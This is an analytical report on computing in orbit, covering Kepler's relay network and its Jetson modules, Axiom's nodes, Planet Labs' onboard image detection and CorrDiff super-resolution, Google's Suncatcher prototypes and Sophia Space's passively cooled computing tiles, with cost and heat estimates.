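Kepler's announcements show that each type of link has worked. They do not include measured speeds, delays or hours of service, or describe the full path of any customer's data. Paying customers are some evidence that the network is useful, but so far only Kepler and its investors have described how well it performs.

### What the Jetson modules do

The 40 Jetson Orin modules, an average of four per satellite, have two jobs. The first, which Mitry described in Nvidia's March release, is to manage and route data across the network. Routes change constantly as customers and ground stations move in and out of view and clouds block some links. Kepler has not explained how much of this work needs AI. Satellites follow predictable paths, so an ordinary processor can work out most routes in advance. The modules may be more useful for responding to faults, weather and sudden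 demand.

The other job is to run customers' software. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) lists analyzing images, combining data from several sensors, and studying radio signals as uses. Kepler designed the system to keep customers' programs separate, as on a shared cloud server. A program can run on one satellite or several, and the network can move it if a satellite becomes unavailable. This is a practical answer to the repair problem if the other satellites have spare capacity.

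Processing images on a relay satellite saves less transmission than processing them on the satellite that took them, because the raw data still has to cross the first laser link. But the customer's satellite doesn't need AI hardware, and the relay can combine the customer's data with another satellite's. A sensor mounted on a Kepler satellite has the same advantages, and its raw data doesn't have to cross a laser link before it is processed.

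The total computing power is modest. Kepler has not named the version of Jetson Orin, but even 40 of the fastest would have a lower combined peak speed than three H100s. Four Orins would draw at most about 240 watts, and a 0.6-square-metre radiator at 300 K could shed that heat. Kepler can therefore fit four on a medium-sized satellite without the folding radiators that Starcloud needs.

The lasers also limit how closely the modules can work together. H100s in the same server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, almost 3,000 times the speed of one of Kepler's links. The network is much better suited to jobs that split into independent parts, such as checking a different image on each module, than to running a single large model across ten satellites.

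BetaKit called the satellites data centres in an August headline, and John Ruffolo, one of Kepler's investors, wrote that the "data centre in the sky" had become reality. Jetson Orin is not a data-centre-class processor, so Kepler's service is closer to onboard processing that several customers can share. This works in Kepler's favour, because experts expect large orbital data centres only in the 2030s and think processing data collected in orbit will come first, according to the American Bazaar.

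### Customers and the next launches

Kepler had 18 customers in April 2026, including Sophia Space, which planned to test its software on Kepler's satellites. Over the past year Kepler has announced contracts with the European and Canadian space agencies and with OroraTech, NorthStar and Vyoma. OroraTech detects wildfires from orbit, and the other two track satellites and debris. Kepler says its number of customers has grown tenfold in a year but does not disclose its revenue.

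Defence is becoming Kepler's main business. On 30 November the company announced that it had raised $430 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Mitry said much of the money would go towards detecting and tracking airborne threats (Ladurantaye, 2026, *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit*; the headline figure is in Canadian dollars). Kepler plans to own or operate some of the sensors itself, so it would use its own network as well as carry data for others.

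Mitry's example is a missile fired from Russia towards Canada. He spoke of threats moving at Mach 15 or faster, which would include some hypersonic weapons but not the "fast jets" that Ladurantaye also lists. An object at Mach 15 covers about 270 km a minute, or almost 6,000 km during the 22-minute wait shown in the table, so an image that had to wait for a ground station would be useless. A computer in orbit with a constant link to the ground is therefore worth far more to this customer than you would expect from its processing speed.

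Kepler plans to launch about 30 satellites in 2028, with more in 2029 and 2030. Several Falcon 9s and a Rocket Lab Neutron will carry the 2028 group. The Neutron will fly from Virginia, according to Telecompaper's *Kepler picks Rocket Lab for dedicated satellite launch in 2028*. The *Kepler Connect* brochure puts the first of these launches in early 2028. That is close to the schedule Kepler gave in 2025, when it expected to launch the second group about two years after the first.

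The new satellites should support links of up to 100 gigabits a second, which would carry the 50 GB of images in four seconds. They should also work with existing 2.5-gigabit terminals, so current customers won't have to replace hardware already in orbit. Kepler says it will add computing power with each group of satellites. It has not yet published the new satellites' specifications or said whether they will use Jetson Orin again or a larger Nvidia product such as IGX Thor.

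### Axiom's computer on the space station

Axiom's computing work began on the International Space Station in 2022, when its first private crew ran a Snowcone, a portable computer from Amazon Web Services about the size of a tissue box. On its product page for orbital data centres, Axiom calls this the first commercial AI inference in orbit. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 had already used an Intel chip to pick out cloudy images in 2020, so Axiom's claim depends on what counts as commercial.

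A prototype called Data Center Unit-1, or AxDCU-1, reached the station in August 2025, and Axiom installed it that autumn. It runs Red Hat Device Edge, Linux-based software for small computers in remote places. Developers can pack a program with everything it needs, test it on the ground and run the same package in orbit. Axiom wants to use the unit to test cloud computing, AI, security software and ways to combine data from different sources. Axiom's page lists these tests as future work and gives no results.

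A computer inside a space station avoids some of the problems that a computer on a satellite faces. Fans can cool it because it sits in air, the station's radiators get rid of the heat, and the crew can replace broken parts. The test is therefore good evidence about software and about how commercial chips handle the radiation inside the station, but weak evidence about cooling or reliability on an uncrewed satellite.

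Axiom Space and Spacebilt are also planning a larger computer for the station. Skyloom would supply an optical terminal, and Phison and Microchip would supply other hardware. The terminal is the main addition because it would let passing satellites store and process data on the station, while AxDCU-1 mainly serves work on board.

### Axiom's nodes on Kepler's satellites

Axiom's first two orbital data centre nodes launched with Kepler's ten satellites in January 2026. The nodes are computers on Kepler satellites, although phrases such as "free-flying nodes" can suggest that Axiom has two satellites of its own. According to Kepler's 2025 announcement, Axiom bought two computing payloads and has options to buy more.

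| Computer | Location | Who owns and runs what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxDCU-1 | International Space Station | Axiom's computer, on the station's power and cooling | Installed in autumn 2025 |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | Kepler satellites | Axiom owns the computers; Kepler owns and runs the satellites and lasers | In orbit since January 2026 |
| Larger station computer | International Space Station | Axiom with Spacebilt | Planned |
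| Axiom Station data centre | Axiom's own station | Axiom | Planned |

Through this arrangement, Axiom got into orbit without building a satellite, and Kepler gained a buyer for its computers before they had flown. The two companies have also agreed to sell network and computing services together. But Axiom depends on a supplier that sells a very similar service, since Kepler leases computing on the same satellites to its own customers.

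Neither company has disclosed which Nvidia product Axiom uses. Jetson Orin is the most likely, because Kepler described the payloads it sold to Axiom as part of each satellite's standard equipment, which turned out to be Jetson Orin. If each of Axiom's nodes is one satellite's set of four modules, Axiom owns eight of the 40 modules, which together have about half the peak speed of one H100. Nvidia may also have had hardware on the station or on the ground in mind when it named Axiom in March.

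Kepler gives the speed of the laser links as 2.5 gigabits a second. Axiom's page lists 2.5 gigabytes a second, eight times as fast, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since Kepler makes the network. Axiom Space had earlier announced a plan with Kepler and Skyloom for links of up to 10 gigabits a second, four times the satellites' current speed.

### Who would pay for Axiom's computing

Axiom Space (2025) wants to sell storage and AI processing that other satellites and spacecraft can use directly. A customer's satellite would send raw images to a node, which would process them and send down only the result. If the link to the ground failed, the node could store the result or act on it by alerting another satellite. Axiom names national security, civil, commercial and international customers, and also hopes to serve researchers on its station.

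Such customers might pay far more for computing in orbit than on the ground, because they would otherwise have to pay to send down the raw data. At Kepler's live price, bringing down 50 GB of images costs $500, while a 50 MB result costs 50 cents. A rented GPU on the ground might process the images for less than a dollar, so a node's operator could charge hundreds of times as much and still save the customer money.

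This works only if carrying the raw data to the node is cheap, and neither company has published a price for that. The customer must also need the answer within an hour, because anyone who can wait longer can pay $75 for the same 50 GB and use any data centre on Earth. The likely customers are therefore in defence and in emergency response, such as to wildfires, where a late answer is worth little.

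Axiom also promotes its data centres as independent of the ground. A copy of important data in orbit would survive a flood or a cut cable, and some military users would rather not send data through foreign ground stations. Axiom even claims that its data centres operate "beyond national jurisdictions", which is wrong for the same reason as Starcloud's similar claim. Axiom is an American company with computers on a Canadian company's satellites, so its customers may have to deal with both countries' laws.

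For 2030 and beyond, Axiom talks of growing "from kilowatts to megawatts". A megawatt is 2,500 times the 400 watts that Kepler's hosting brochure offers as a minimum for a customer's equipment. A megawatt system would also need far more radiator area than a satellite of Kepler's size could carry, and Axiom has not shown a design for one.

### Whether the plans depend on Axiom's station

Axiom announced in 2023 that it would put a data centre inside its own space station and connect it to Kepler's network, according to Aviation Week. The station is not yet in orbit. Under the assembly plan that Axiom presented in December 2024, a module for power and cooling would launch to the International Space Station in 2027 at the earliest. It would later detach and join a living module to form an independent station, as early as 2028.

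AxDCU-1 and its planned successor depend on the International Space Station, which NASA intends to retire around the end of the decade. Axiom's nodes on Kepler's satellites do not need a station, and Axiom can add more when Kepler launches its next group in 2028. If Axiom's own station is late, the company could lose its only place for computers that a crew can repair, but it would still have a computing business. The bigger risk may be financial, because a station costs far more than a few computers on someone else's satellites, and Axiom has to pay for both.

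## Planet Labs: processing images of the Earth in orbit and on the ground

Three NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010. The company photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day and sells the images, and information drawn from them, to government agencies and to companies in farming, forestry and finance. Planet uses Nvidia's hardware to process its own images, in orbit and on the ground. It also works with Google on test satellites that carry Google's chips.

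The daily pictures, sold as PlanetScope, come from a large fleet of small satellites that scan continuously. Each pixel covers a patch of ground about 3 m wide, which is fine enough to outline a field or a warehouse but too coarse to tell a car from a van. For a closer look, Planet points larger satellites at places its customers choose. The newest of these, the Pelicans, can show details about half a metre across.

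At 3 m per pixel, one picture of all the Earth's land has about 17 trillion pixels. With eight colour bands per pixel and two bytes per band, it would fill about 265 terabytes. Compression and gaps in coverage reduce the real volume to tens of terabytes a day. In its March 2026 announcement with Nvidia, Planet described its archive only as "petabyte-scale". At 30 terabytes a day, the archive would grow by 11 petabytes a year, so a decade of images probably comes to many tens of petabytes.

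### Where the hours go

Before a customer can use a picture, the satellite has to send it to a ground station, and Planet's computers have to correct it and often search it for something. Planet (2026) expects processing on the satellite to cut the delay from hours to minutes, but it has not published how long each step takes.

The table shows which steps matter for an example Pelican image, which covers an area 10 km square with half-metre pixels and four colour bands and takes up about 3.2 GB. The table assumes an 800-megabit radio and one pass over a ground station per orbit, as in the first column of the Kepler example. It also assumes that processing takes two hours on ordinary servers, or one minute on a GPU, whether in orbit or on the ground.

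| Arrangement | Longest wait to send | Time to send | Processing | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers on the ground | 85 min | 32 s | 2 h | 3 h 26 min |
| GPUs on the ground | 85 min | 32 s | 1 min | 87 min |
| Onboard model, result sent at the next pass | 85 min | Under 1 s | 1 min, during the wait | 85 min |
| Onboard model, result sent through other satellites | None | Under 1 s | 1 min | About 1 min |
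| Whole image sent through a fast relay, GPUs on the ground | None | 10 s | 1 min | Just over 1 min |

Planet has many ground stations, so its actual waits are shorter. But running the model onboard saves only two minutes on its own compared with using a GPU on the ground, because the satellite still has to wait for a station before it can send the result. Planet therefore plans to combine the Jetson modules with high-speed links between satellites.

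With such links, sending the whole image is almost as fast as sending the result, but at Kepler's live price the image would cost $32 to bring down and the result almost nothing. Saving money and link capacity is therefore at least as strong a reason to run the model onboard as saving time.

### Aircraft at Alice Springs

In June 2024 Planet announced that its Pelican-2 satellite would carry a Jetson module. The first published result came 21 months later, from Pelican-4. On 25 March 2026 the satellite photographed the airport at Alice Springs, in central Australia, from an altitude of 500 km. A model running on its Jetson Orin then searched the picture for aircraft and found them "in moments", according to Planet, which did not give an exact time.

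Planet reported 80% detection accuracy on raw imagery but did not say how it calculated the figure. It could mean that the model found 80% of the aircraft, in which case a customer monitoring an airfield with 50 aircraft would miss ten, or that 80% of its detections were correct, in which case one alert in five would be false. Planet says it is working on both kinds of error.

Working on raw imagery makes the task harder because the picture has not yet been corrected for haze or distortion. The test was easy in other ways. Alice Springs has a dry climate and a storage yard where airliners are parked in the open, so the aircraft were large, still and probably in plain view. Finding small boats among waves, or vehicles under trees, would be much harder.

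Planet plans to produce two kinds of file on the satellite from the model's output, and both can be much smaller than the original image. GeoJSON is a text format that can list each object with its coordinates. A list of 50 aircraft would take up perhaps 15 kilobytes, about 200,000 times less than the example image. GeoTIFF is an image format with map positions built in. GeoTIFF clips 100 m wide around the same 50 aircraft would total about 16 megabytes, 200 times less than the whole image. Many customers will want the clips so that a person can check the model's results.

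Mapping a detected aircraft accurately takes further work, because at an altitude of 500 km, an error of a hundredth of a degree in the satellite's estimate of where it is pointing shifts the aircraft's mapped position by about 87 m. Planet designed the system to correct this error in orbit too, but it reported only the detection from the March test. The software runs in containers, sealed packages that keep programs from interfering with each other, so Planet can replace a model without changing the rest of the satellite.

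Satellite Today (2026) repeated Planet's description of the test as one of the first times an Earth-imaging satellite had analysed its own pictures with AI. No second demonstration had appeared by early December, and Planet has not reported how long any customer waited for an onboard result. However, Nvidia says on its mid-2026 product page that Planet uses Nvidia technology to turn images into "real-time intelligence in orbit", although Planet called its onboard models early-stage.

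### The next Pelicans and Owl

Planet has tested Nvidia's newer Thor module for use in space and is building it into the next generation of Pelicans and the planned Owl fleet. It gave no launch dates for either in its March announcement. Planet calls the module the "IGX Jetson Thor", which mixes the names of two Nvidia product lines that use the same chip.

Nvidia rates the Jetson version of Thor at about 7.5 times the AI performance of the fastest Jetson Orin. As with Space-1, part of the gain comes from measuring the new chip in a 4-bit format that the older one lacks, and in 8-bit arithmetic the ratio is closer to four. The Thor module can draw up to 130 watts, about twice as much as the Orin. A radiator of about a third of a square metre could shed that heat, so a satellite of Pelican's size should be able to cool it. A faster module matters most for Owl, if Planet wants to search every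 image a scanning satellite takes instead of a few chosen scenes.

### Faster processing on the ground

Most of Planet's images will still go through computers on Earth. Planet and Nvidia are working on moving three of the slowest steps to GPUs:

- Compositing joins separate frames into one picture.
- Orthorectification corrects for the terrain and the angle of the camera, so that each pixel lands in the right place on a map. Without it, a hilltop 500 m high photographed from 20 degrees off vertical would appear about 180 m from its true position.
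- Atmospheric compensation removes the effect of haze and scattered light, so that a field photographed on two days looks different only if the field has changed.

All three repeat much the same arithmetic for millions of pixels, which suits a GPU. Planet wants to go from raw pixels to usable information "in a few seconds instead of hours". That is a bigger speedup than the hundredfold increase Nvidia promises for its GPUs, which would shorten a two-hour job to 72 seconds. Planet's older system processes images in batches, so the comparison may include time they spend waiting. In March the companies were still preparing a demonstration, and Planet has not published any timings.

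Planet is writing the new software in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so that the same code can run in a cloud data centre, at a ground station or on a satellite with a Thor module. Processing at the ground station would avoid sending the raw images to a distant data centre. But CUDA code runs only on Nvidia's chips, which makes it expensive for Planet to change supplier.

The companies are also designing a way to search the archive by content. A model would convert each piece of an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for places that look alike. A customer could then pick out one illegal airstrip in a forest and search for others like it, even if nobody had labelled airstrips in the images. Planet (2025) told the US government that it was already using vision language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to answer questions about its images. In the longer term,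 Planet hopes its archive will provide training data for "Large Earth Models", as text from the internet has for language models.

### How CorrDiff works

In the March release, Planet's chief executive named CorrDiff, a model that Nvidia's researchers developed for weather data. In *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023) tested it on the area around Taiwan.

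Global weather data divides the atmosphere into squares about 25 km wide, too coarse to show how wind bends around a mountain. Weather agencies get finer detail by running a physical simulation of a smaller region, which takes a lot of computing. CorrDiff is trained to imitate the simulation's output. Its input is a 36 by 36 grid with 12 quantities at each point. Its output is a 448 by 448 grid, with points about 2 km apart and four quantities at each: temperature, two components of the wind, and radar reflectivity, which indicates rain. The output contains about 52 times as many numbers as the input, so the input alone can't determine them all, and the model has to supply the rest from what it learned in training.

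CorrDiff does this in two steps, which add up to the finished field:

x = μ + r

Here x is the fine field, and μ is the average of all the fine fields that could correspond to the coarse input y. The residual r is the difference between x and μ.

1. A regression network estimates μ. It learns by minimising its squared error, and the safest answer by that measure is an average. If a band of rain could lie in either of two valleys, the network puts light rain in both.
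2. A diffusion model generates r. In training, it sees residuals with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes it in about a dozen rounds, guided by the coarse input, until a plausible residual is left. Adding this to μ puts the rain in one valley.

Starting again from different noise gives another version, perhaps with the rain in the other valley. Mardani and colleagues produced 32 versions for each point in time they tested.

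They had first tried a diffusion model without the regression step, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent pictures. Splitting the task helps because the total variation in the fine fields has two parts:

Var(x) = Var(μ) + Var(r)

The regression step handles the first part, so the diffusion model only has to learn the second. This helps most with something like a typhoon, whose broad shape is already visible in the coarse data.

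The researchers trained the model on three years of simulated weather and tested it on 205 points in time from a fourth year. The table gives the average errors, where lower is better. The last column scores the whole set of 32 versions on how closely they cluster around the true value, with a penalty if their spread is too narrow. For a single prediction the score equals the average error, so the columns are comparable.

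| Quantity | Coarse input, interpolated | Regression only | Average of 32 CorrDiff versions | All 32 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Eastward wind (m/s) | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | Not in the input | 2.51 | 2.54 | 1.90 |

The diffusion step hardly changed the best single estimate, but it added realistic fine structure and a range of possible outcomes. That range was too narrow, and the true value often fell outside all 32 versions, so a user who treated it as a margin of error would be overconfident. The model also improved the representation of Typhoon Haikui, raising the peak of the storm's average wind profile from 22 to 33 metres a second, compared with 45 in the simulation.

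Other groups have since retrained the method for new data. *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) applies it to the sea with almost no change to the design. In January 2026 Nvidia (2026) released a version for the continental United States.

### From weather to photographs

Planet wants to use CorrDiff for super-resolution, which makes PlanetScope images look as if a sharper camera had taken them. It hopes to get "new levels of detail" from pictures already in its archive. This could be valuable because past scenes can't be photographed again with a better camera.

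Planet calls the method "physics-informed". That description has some basis for weather, since CorrDiff learned from a physical simulation and Mardani and colleagues borrowed the two-step split from fluid dynamics. No comparable equations describe a photograph of a town. The model can learn what roofs and roads usually look like, but this statistical pattern can't guarantee that a particular roof is there. However, Mardani and colleagues consider sharpening photographs a much simpler task than refining weather data.

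Training needs pairs of coarse and sharp images of the same place. The easy way to get them is to blur sharp images artificially. *Mind the Gap* (Kopeć, Jabłońska et al., 2026) tested how well this works by training five diffusion models to reach PlanetScope's sharpness, then giving them real images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite with 10 m pixels. The models trained on artificially blurred images did much worse on real ones. Training on real pairs also caused problems, because two satellites differ in colour response and calibration as well as sharpness.

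The five models did not include CorrDiff, and PlanetScope supplied the sharp image in each pair, whereas Planet intends to use it for the coarse one. The result is still a warning for Planet, which faces the same choice of training data. Planet has the advantage of owning satellites that take sharper images of many of the same places, but it has not said which image pairs it uses.

### Telling generated detail from measurement

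A model that sharpens 3 m pixels to 1 m produces nine pixels for every one the satellite measured. It may turn a bright smudge in a car park into a clear picture of a lorry. The smudge may be a lorry, but the sharpened image is no better evidence of that than the original, and an analyst counting military vehicles or an insurer assessing damage could easily mistake the added detail for something the satellite observed.

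Common measures of image quality don't catch invented details well. According to *Hallucination Score* (2025), such details are largely independent both of how closely an image matches the original and of how good it looks. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision language model to check whether the content of a sharpened image is supported by a true sharp image of the same scene. Its results agree well with people's judgments. Because it needs the true image, it can help Planet test a product before release but can't check a picture for which no sharper one exists.

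*InfScene-SR* (2026) applies three checks to sharpened satellite scenes, and customers could use versions of them:

- Shrink the sharpened image back to the original pixel size and compare it with what the satellite recorded. A large difference means that the model has changed the evidence. A close match proves less, because many different sharp images shrink to the same coarse one.
- Where a true sharp image exists, map the differences. An invented or deleted object shows up as a compact bright spot.
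- Run the intended analysis on both images. In the paper's test, a program that outlines objects scored 0.755 on the sharpened images, almost the same as on the true ones (0.758), and better than on simply enlarged ones (0.725).

Of these checks, only the first works without a true sharp image. With CorrDiff, a user can also generate several versions from different noise and distrust anything that appears in only some of them. The Taiwan results show that all the versions can be wrong together. For a current image, the best check is to photograph the place with a Pelican. Planet could make these checks easier by delivering the original with every sharpened image and marking which one is generated, but it did not describe any such safeguards in March.

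### The Suncatcher satellites

Planet's work with Google is separate from its agreement with Nvidia. Google has held shares in Planet since 2017, when Planet took over Google's satellite imaging business. Google also chose Planet as its partner for the first Project Suncatcher satellites. These satellites carry Google's TPUs, so their results will be of little use in judging Nvidia's hardware.

The first Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is already in orbit, as Beals (2026) announced on 1 October in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. It flew on Transporter-18, the same SpaceX rideshare as Cowboy Space's Reason-1. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it carries four TPUs and has about a kilowatt of solar power. Planet is responsible for getting the satellite running. Google will then test the chips, which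 it had already exposed to a proton beam on the ground, with a version of its Gemma model that answers simple questions. Google hopes the mission will last a year.

The chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. At one kilowatt, 15 minutes of computing releases enough heat to warm 50 kg of aluminium by 20°C, so the satellite's own structure could absorb it and release it slowly afterwards. Even so, the radiators are among the heaviest parts on board. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the flight "a very minimal test". It should show whether TPUs survive launch and radiation, but with such short runs it won't show that a satellite can cool them around the clock.

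Instead of the two prototypes that Google first planned, the project now has three stages:

| Launch | What will fly | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026, on a Falcon 9 | One satellite with four TPUs | Testing the chips in launch, radiation and heat |
| 2027 | Two more satellites | Testing the connection between them |
| First quarter of 2029, on a New Glenn | Several satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as a server rack | Testing intensive computing on solar power |

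The New Glenn launch, which Google ordered from Blue Origin on 19 November 2026, is thus a later and much larger experiment that does not replace or delay the small test satellites. Google's *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026) is easy to misread as announcing the project's first launch of any kind. A rack of Google's recent TPUs holds 64 chips, so each satellite on the New Glenn launch could carry about 16 times as many chips as the prototype, and would have to cool them for far longer than 15 minutes.

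The 2029 launch date depends partly on Blue Origin, which is recovering from delays and an explosion on its launch pad in May, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). The report mentions Planet only in connection with the first prototype, and it is unclear who will build the 2029 satellites.

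## Sophia Space: passively cooled computers for hire

Sophia Space, a start-up in Pasadena, California, is developing flat computing modules that shed their heat without pumps or fluid. It plans to sell them to satellite operators and to rent out computing on satellites of its own. By early December 2026 it had run its operating software on Kepler's satellites but had not flown any hardware.

Like Cowboy Space, Sophia grew out of the idea of beaming solar power to Earth. Leon Alkalai, a veteran of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, founded the company in 2023 to develop a design from a research project at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech*, chief executive Rob DeMillo says that power beaming worked mathematically but not economically, so Alkalai suggested putting a server on the structure instead. Pipeline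 reports that Sophia and Caltech jointly own the resulting US patent, dated 14 July 2026.

### What is in a tile

Sophia's module, called TILE, measures 1 m by 1 m and is 1 cm thick, according to AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026). GeekWire gives the size as 4 inches square, but a tile that small would collect only about 3 watts, far too little for its four processors.

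The patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), assumes that a tile's solar cells supply 259 watts. DeMillo told Payload that 92% of a tile's energy goes to computing. That would be 238 watts, almost exactly what four of the fastest Jetson Orins draw at full power.

The 92% figure is hard to reconcile with the patent application, in which processors use 59% of the tile's electricity. The application divides the tile into quarters, three for processors and one for a battery and network switches. Converting the power to the voltage the chips need wastes a fifth of it, leaving 51 watts for each computing quarter. Sophia may have improved the design since, or it may count conversion losses as computing. DeMillo's figure for satellites with pumped cooling, 66–72%, is also lower than the 80% implied by Turyshev's allowance for pumps and other equipment.

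Sophia Space's *Orbital compute and data centers*, a copy of the company's website, also advertises processors from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These could be Jetson Thor modules, which use Blackwell technology and draw up to 130 watts, so a tile could run one at full speed and has almost enough power for two. A Blackwell GPU for data centres draws a kilowatt or more, the output of about four tiles.

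### The path of the heat

The patent application describes a tile as a stack of layers. From the sunlit face to the dark one, they are:

1. Solar cells.
2. A mostly empty gap between two plastic films, each 7 micrometres thick. The cells can reach 100°C or more, and the gap keeps most of that heat away from the electronics.
3. A flexible circuit board with the processors and power converters.
4. A heat spreader that touches the hot components. It can be a sheet of pyrolytic graphite, which conducts heat sideways several times better than copper.
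5. An aluminium radiator.

A chip's heat passes into the graphite, spreads sideways, crosses into the aluminium and leaves as infrared radiation. The hard part is the sideways journey, because the sheet is thin. If the heat leaves evenly over a disc around the chip, the temperature difference between the chip's edge and the rim of the disc is roughly:

ΔT = Q/(2πkt) × [ln(R/r) − ½]

Q is the heat in watts, k the conductivity of the sheet, t its thickness, r the radius of the hot component and R the radius of the disc. For a 60-watt Orin with a contact plate 5 cm in radius, in the middle of a quarter of a tile, the temperature difference is about 8°C with graphite 1 mm thick and about 60°C with aluminium of the same thickness.

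An H100 is much harder to cool this way. It draws 700 watts, so it needs the output of 2.7 tiles, and its heat would have to spread across them. With the same graphite, the temperature difference would be about 180°C, and the chip would fail. Reducing the difference to 20°C would take graphite 9 mm thick, weighing about 20 kg per square metre. Heat pipes would be lighter, and the application allows for them. It also mentions microfluidics, tiny channels that carry liquid, but a design that used them would lose much of the simplicity that Sophia advertises.

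### Does passive cooling scale?

Alkalai told GeekWire that the benefit of the design "is really scalability", because a central cooling system becomes almost impossible to build beyond a certain size. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US government's audit office, warns that space does not cool computing hardware efficiently. Both claims can be true because each tile has little heat to shed for its size.

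A square metre of solar cells that absorbs 90% of the sunlight takes in about 1,225 watts. If 259 watts leave as electricity, the other 966 become heat. If the gap behind the cells blocked all heat, the cells would settle at 98°C, close to the patent application's figure, and the back of the tile would be at −6°C. If it blocked none, both faces would be at 58°C. The gap therefore cools the chips but heats the cells, and silicon cells lose 0.3–0.4% of their output for every degree they warm.

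The next table applies the radiation law to one square metre of back surface with an emissivity of 0.9 and a perfect gap. The last column adds Turyshev's allowances for obstructed views and heat from the surroundings.

| Heat from the electronics | Back of the tile, ideal | With Turyshev's allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 259 W, the patent application's tile | −6°C | 38°C |
| 400 W, a tile with much better solar cells | 24°C | 62°C |
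| 700 W, one H100 | 69°C | 101°C |
| 2,800 W, one GPU's share of a rack planned by Cowboy | 211°C | 238°C |

A chip can run comfortably at the radiator temperatures in the first two rows. The third is marginal at best, because the chip is always hotter than the radiator, and the fourth is impossible. A tile powered only by the sunlight it collects can't go much beyond the second row, because even very good solar cells turn only about 30% of sunlight into electricity.

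A passively cooled tile in the middle of an array of 2,500 runs at practically the same temperature as a tile on its own, because each sheds heat from its own back. Passive cooling also removes the need for a separate radiator. In Turyshev's 1 MW example, the backs of the solar panels alone would provide more than twice the radiator area needed. Adding tiles doesn't increase the power of each chip, however. It gives a customer more small processors, spread over a larger area.

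### What it costs to spread the chips out

The tiles are connected only by optical fibres, which carry data. "No power, no thermal, no copper wires," Alkalai said. This prevents a broken tile from cutting off its neighbours' power, but it also stops a busy tile from drawing power from an idle one.

Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 60 m of fibre in about 0.3 microseconds. Bandwidth is a bigger problem, because the Jetson AGX Orin's built-in network port carries 10 gigabits a second, about 1/700 of the rate at which H100s in one server exchange data. Sophia has not published the speed of its fibre links.

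For many jobs this won't matter. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 35 GB and fits in the 64 GB memory of the largest Orin. But the processor has to read all 35 GB to produce each token, or word fragment, which limits it to about six tokens a second for one user. A larger model would have to be split across several processors, which would then wait for each other's data. Kyber Galaxy avoids much of this waiting by packing 72 GPUs into one rack. Spreading those GPUs over enough tiles to supply 200 kW would take a square 28 m on a side.

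### Buying a tile or renting one

In Nvidia's March release, DeMillo described the product as hosted computing that gives customers "dedicated infrastructure" for their own applications. A customer would load its software onto a tile much as it would onto a rented server. Customers can also buy tiles and attach them to their own spacecraft. Aerospace America reports three sizes:

| Size | Tiles | Processors, at four a tile | Power, at 259 W a tile | Location |
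|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tile or small rack | One or a few | Four or more | 259 W each | On the customer's satellite or space station |
| Cluster | About 40 | 160 | 10 kW | In an orbit near the customer's satellite |
| Orbital data centre | About 2,500 | 10,000 | 650 kW | In its own orbit |

DeMillo told Payload that the largest version would supply 1 MW. Each tile would then have to convert 29% of the sunlight falling on it into 400 watts of electricity, which would take some of the best solar cells available. The 1 MW module in the patent application covers 3,600 square metres (60 m by 60 m), a more realistic size for that output.

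DeMillo also expects the 2,500 tiles to fit in a Falcon 9. They should fit by volume, but the rocket can lift only about 17 tonnes to low orbit when its first stage lands for reuse, or about 7 kg per tile. Layers of graphite and aluminium, each 1 mm thick, would take up 5 kg of that.

A single tile appeals to satellite operators because it needs no power or cooling from the host satellite. But it adds weight, and it has to face the Sun while the satellite may need to point a camera at the Earth. Payload says tiles would either sit on an arm, which should help with pointing, or fly separately and connect by laser.

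Sophia would replace the tiles in its own arrays about every six years because radiation and debris damage them, according to Aerospace America. DeMillo sees uses in defence, shipping, air traffic control and wildfire response, which overlap with the likely markets for Axiom's nodes.

### The operating software and the Kepler test

The Sophia Orbital Operating System, or SOOS, assigns each job to a processor. It also installs updates, monitors each tile's temperature and moves work away from tiles that fail. Because the tiles can't share heat or power, moving work between them is the main way to balance an array.

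On 13 April 2026 Sophia agreed with Kepler to test SOOS in orbit. Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech* says the software would run in an isolated container on Kepler's network by the end of the year. According to ISS Tracker's *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links*, Sophia would start deploying "edge compute nodes" on Kepler satellites in late 2026. These nodes were almost certainly the Orin modules already on board, not new hardware, because Kepler's next satellites launch in 2028.

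In November Sophia Space (2026) announced that the test had begun, with SOOS deployed in space for the first time, on several Kepler satellites. EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) notes that the company released no measurements and did not say which satellites it had used. It adds that, according to Payload, SOOS ran on several processors on each of two satellites and moved between the satellites over a laser link. Sophia's announcement did not confirm this.

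If Payload's account is right, the test covered moving work between machines, one of the system's most important functions. It is also evidence that Sophia can install its software on another company's satellites, which matters because Sophia wants to connect to them. Kepler's satellites have their own power and cooling, so the test could not provide any evidence about the tile.

### Money and the first flight

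Sophia raised $3.5 million in 2025 and another $10 million in February 2026. By November it had raised more than $22 million in total, according to ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026), a Russian report based on Datacenter Dynamics. Starcloud has raised about 20 times as much.

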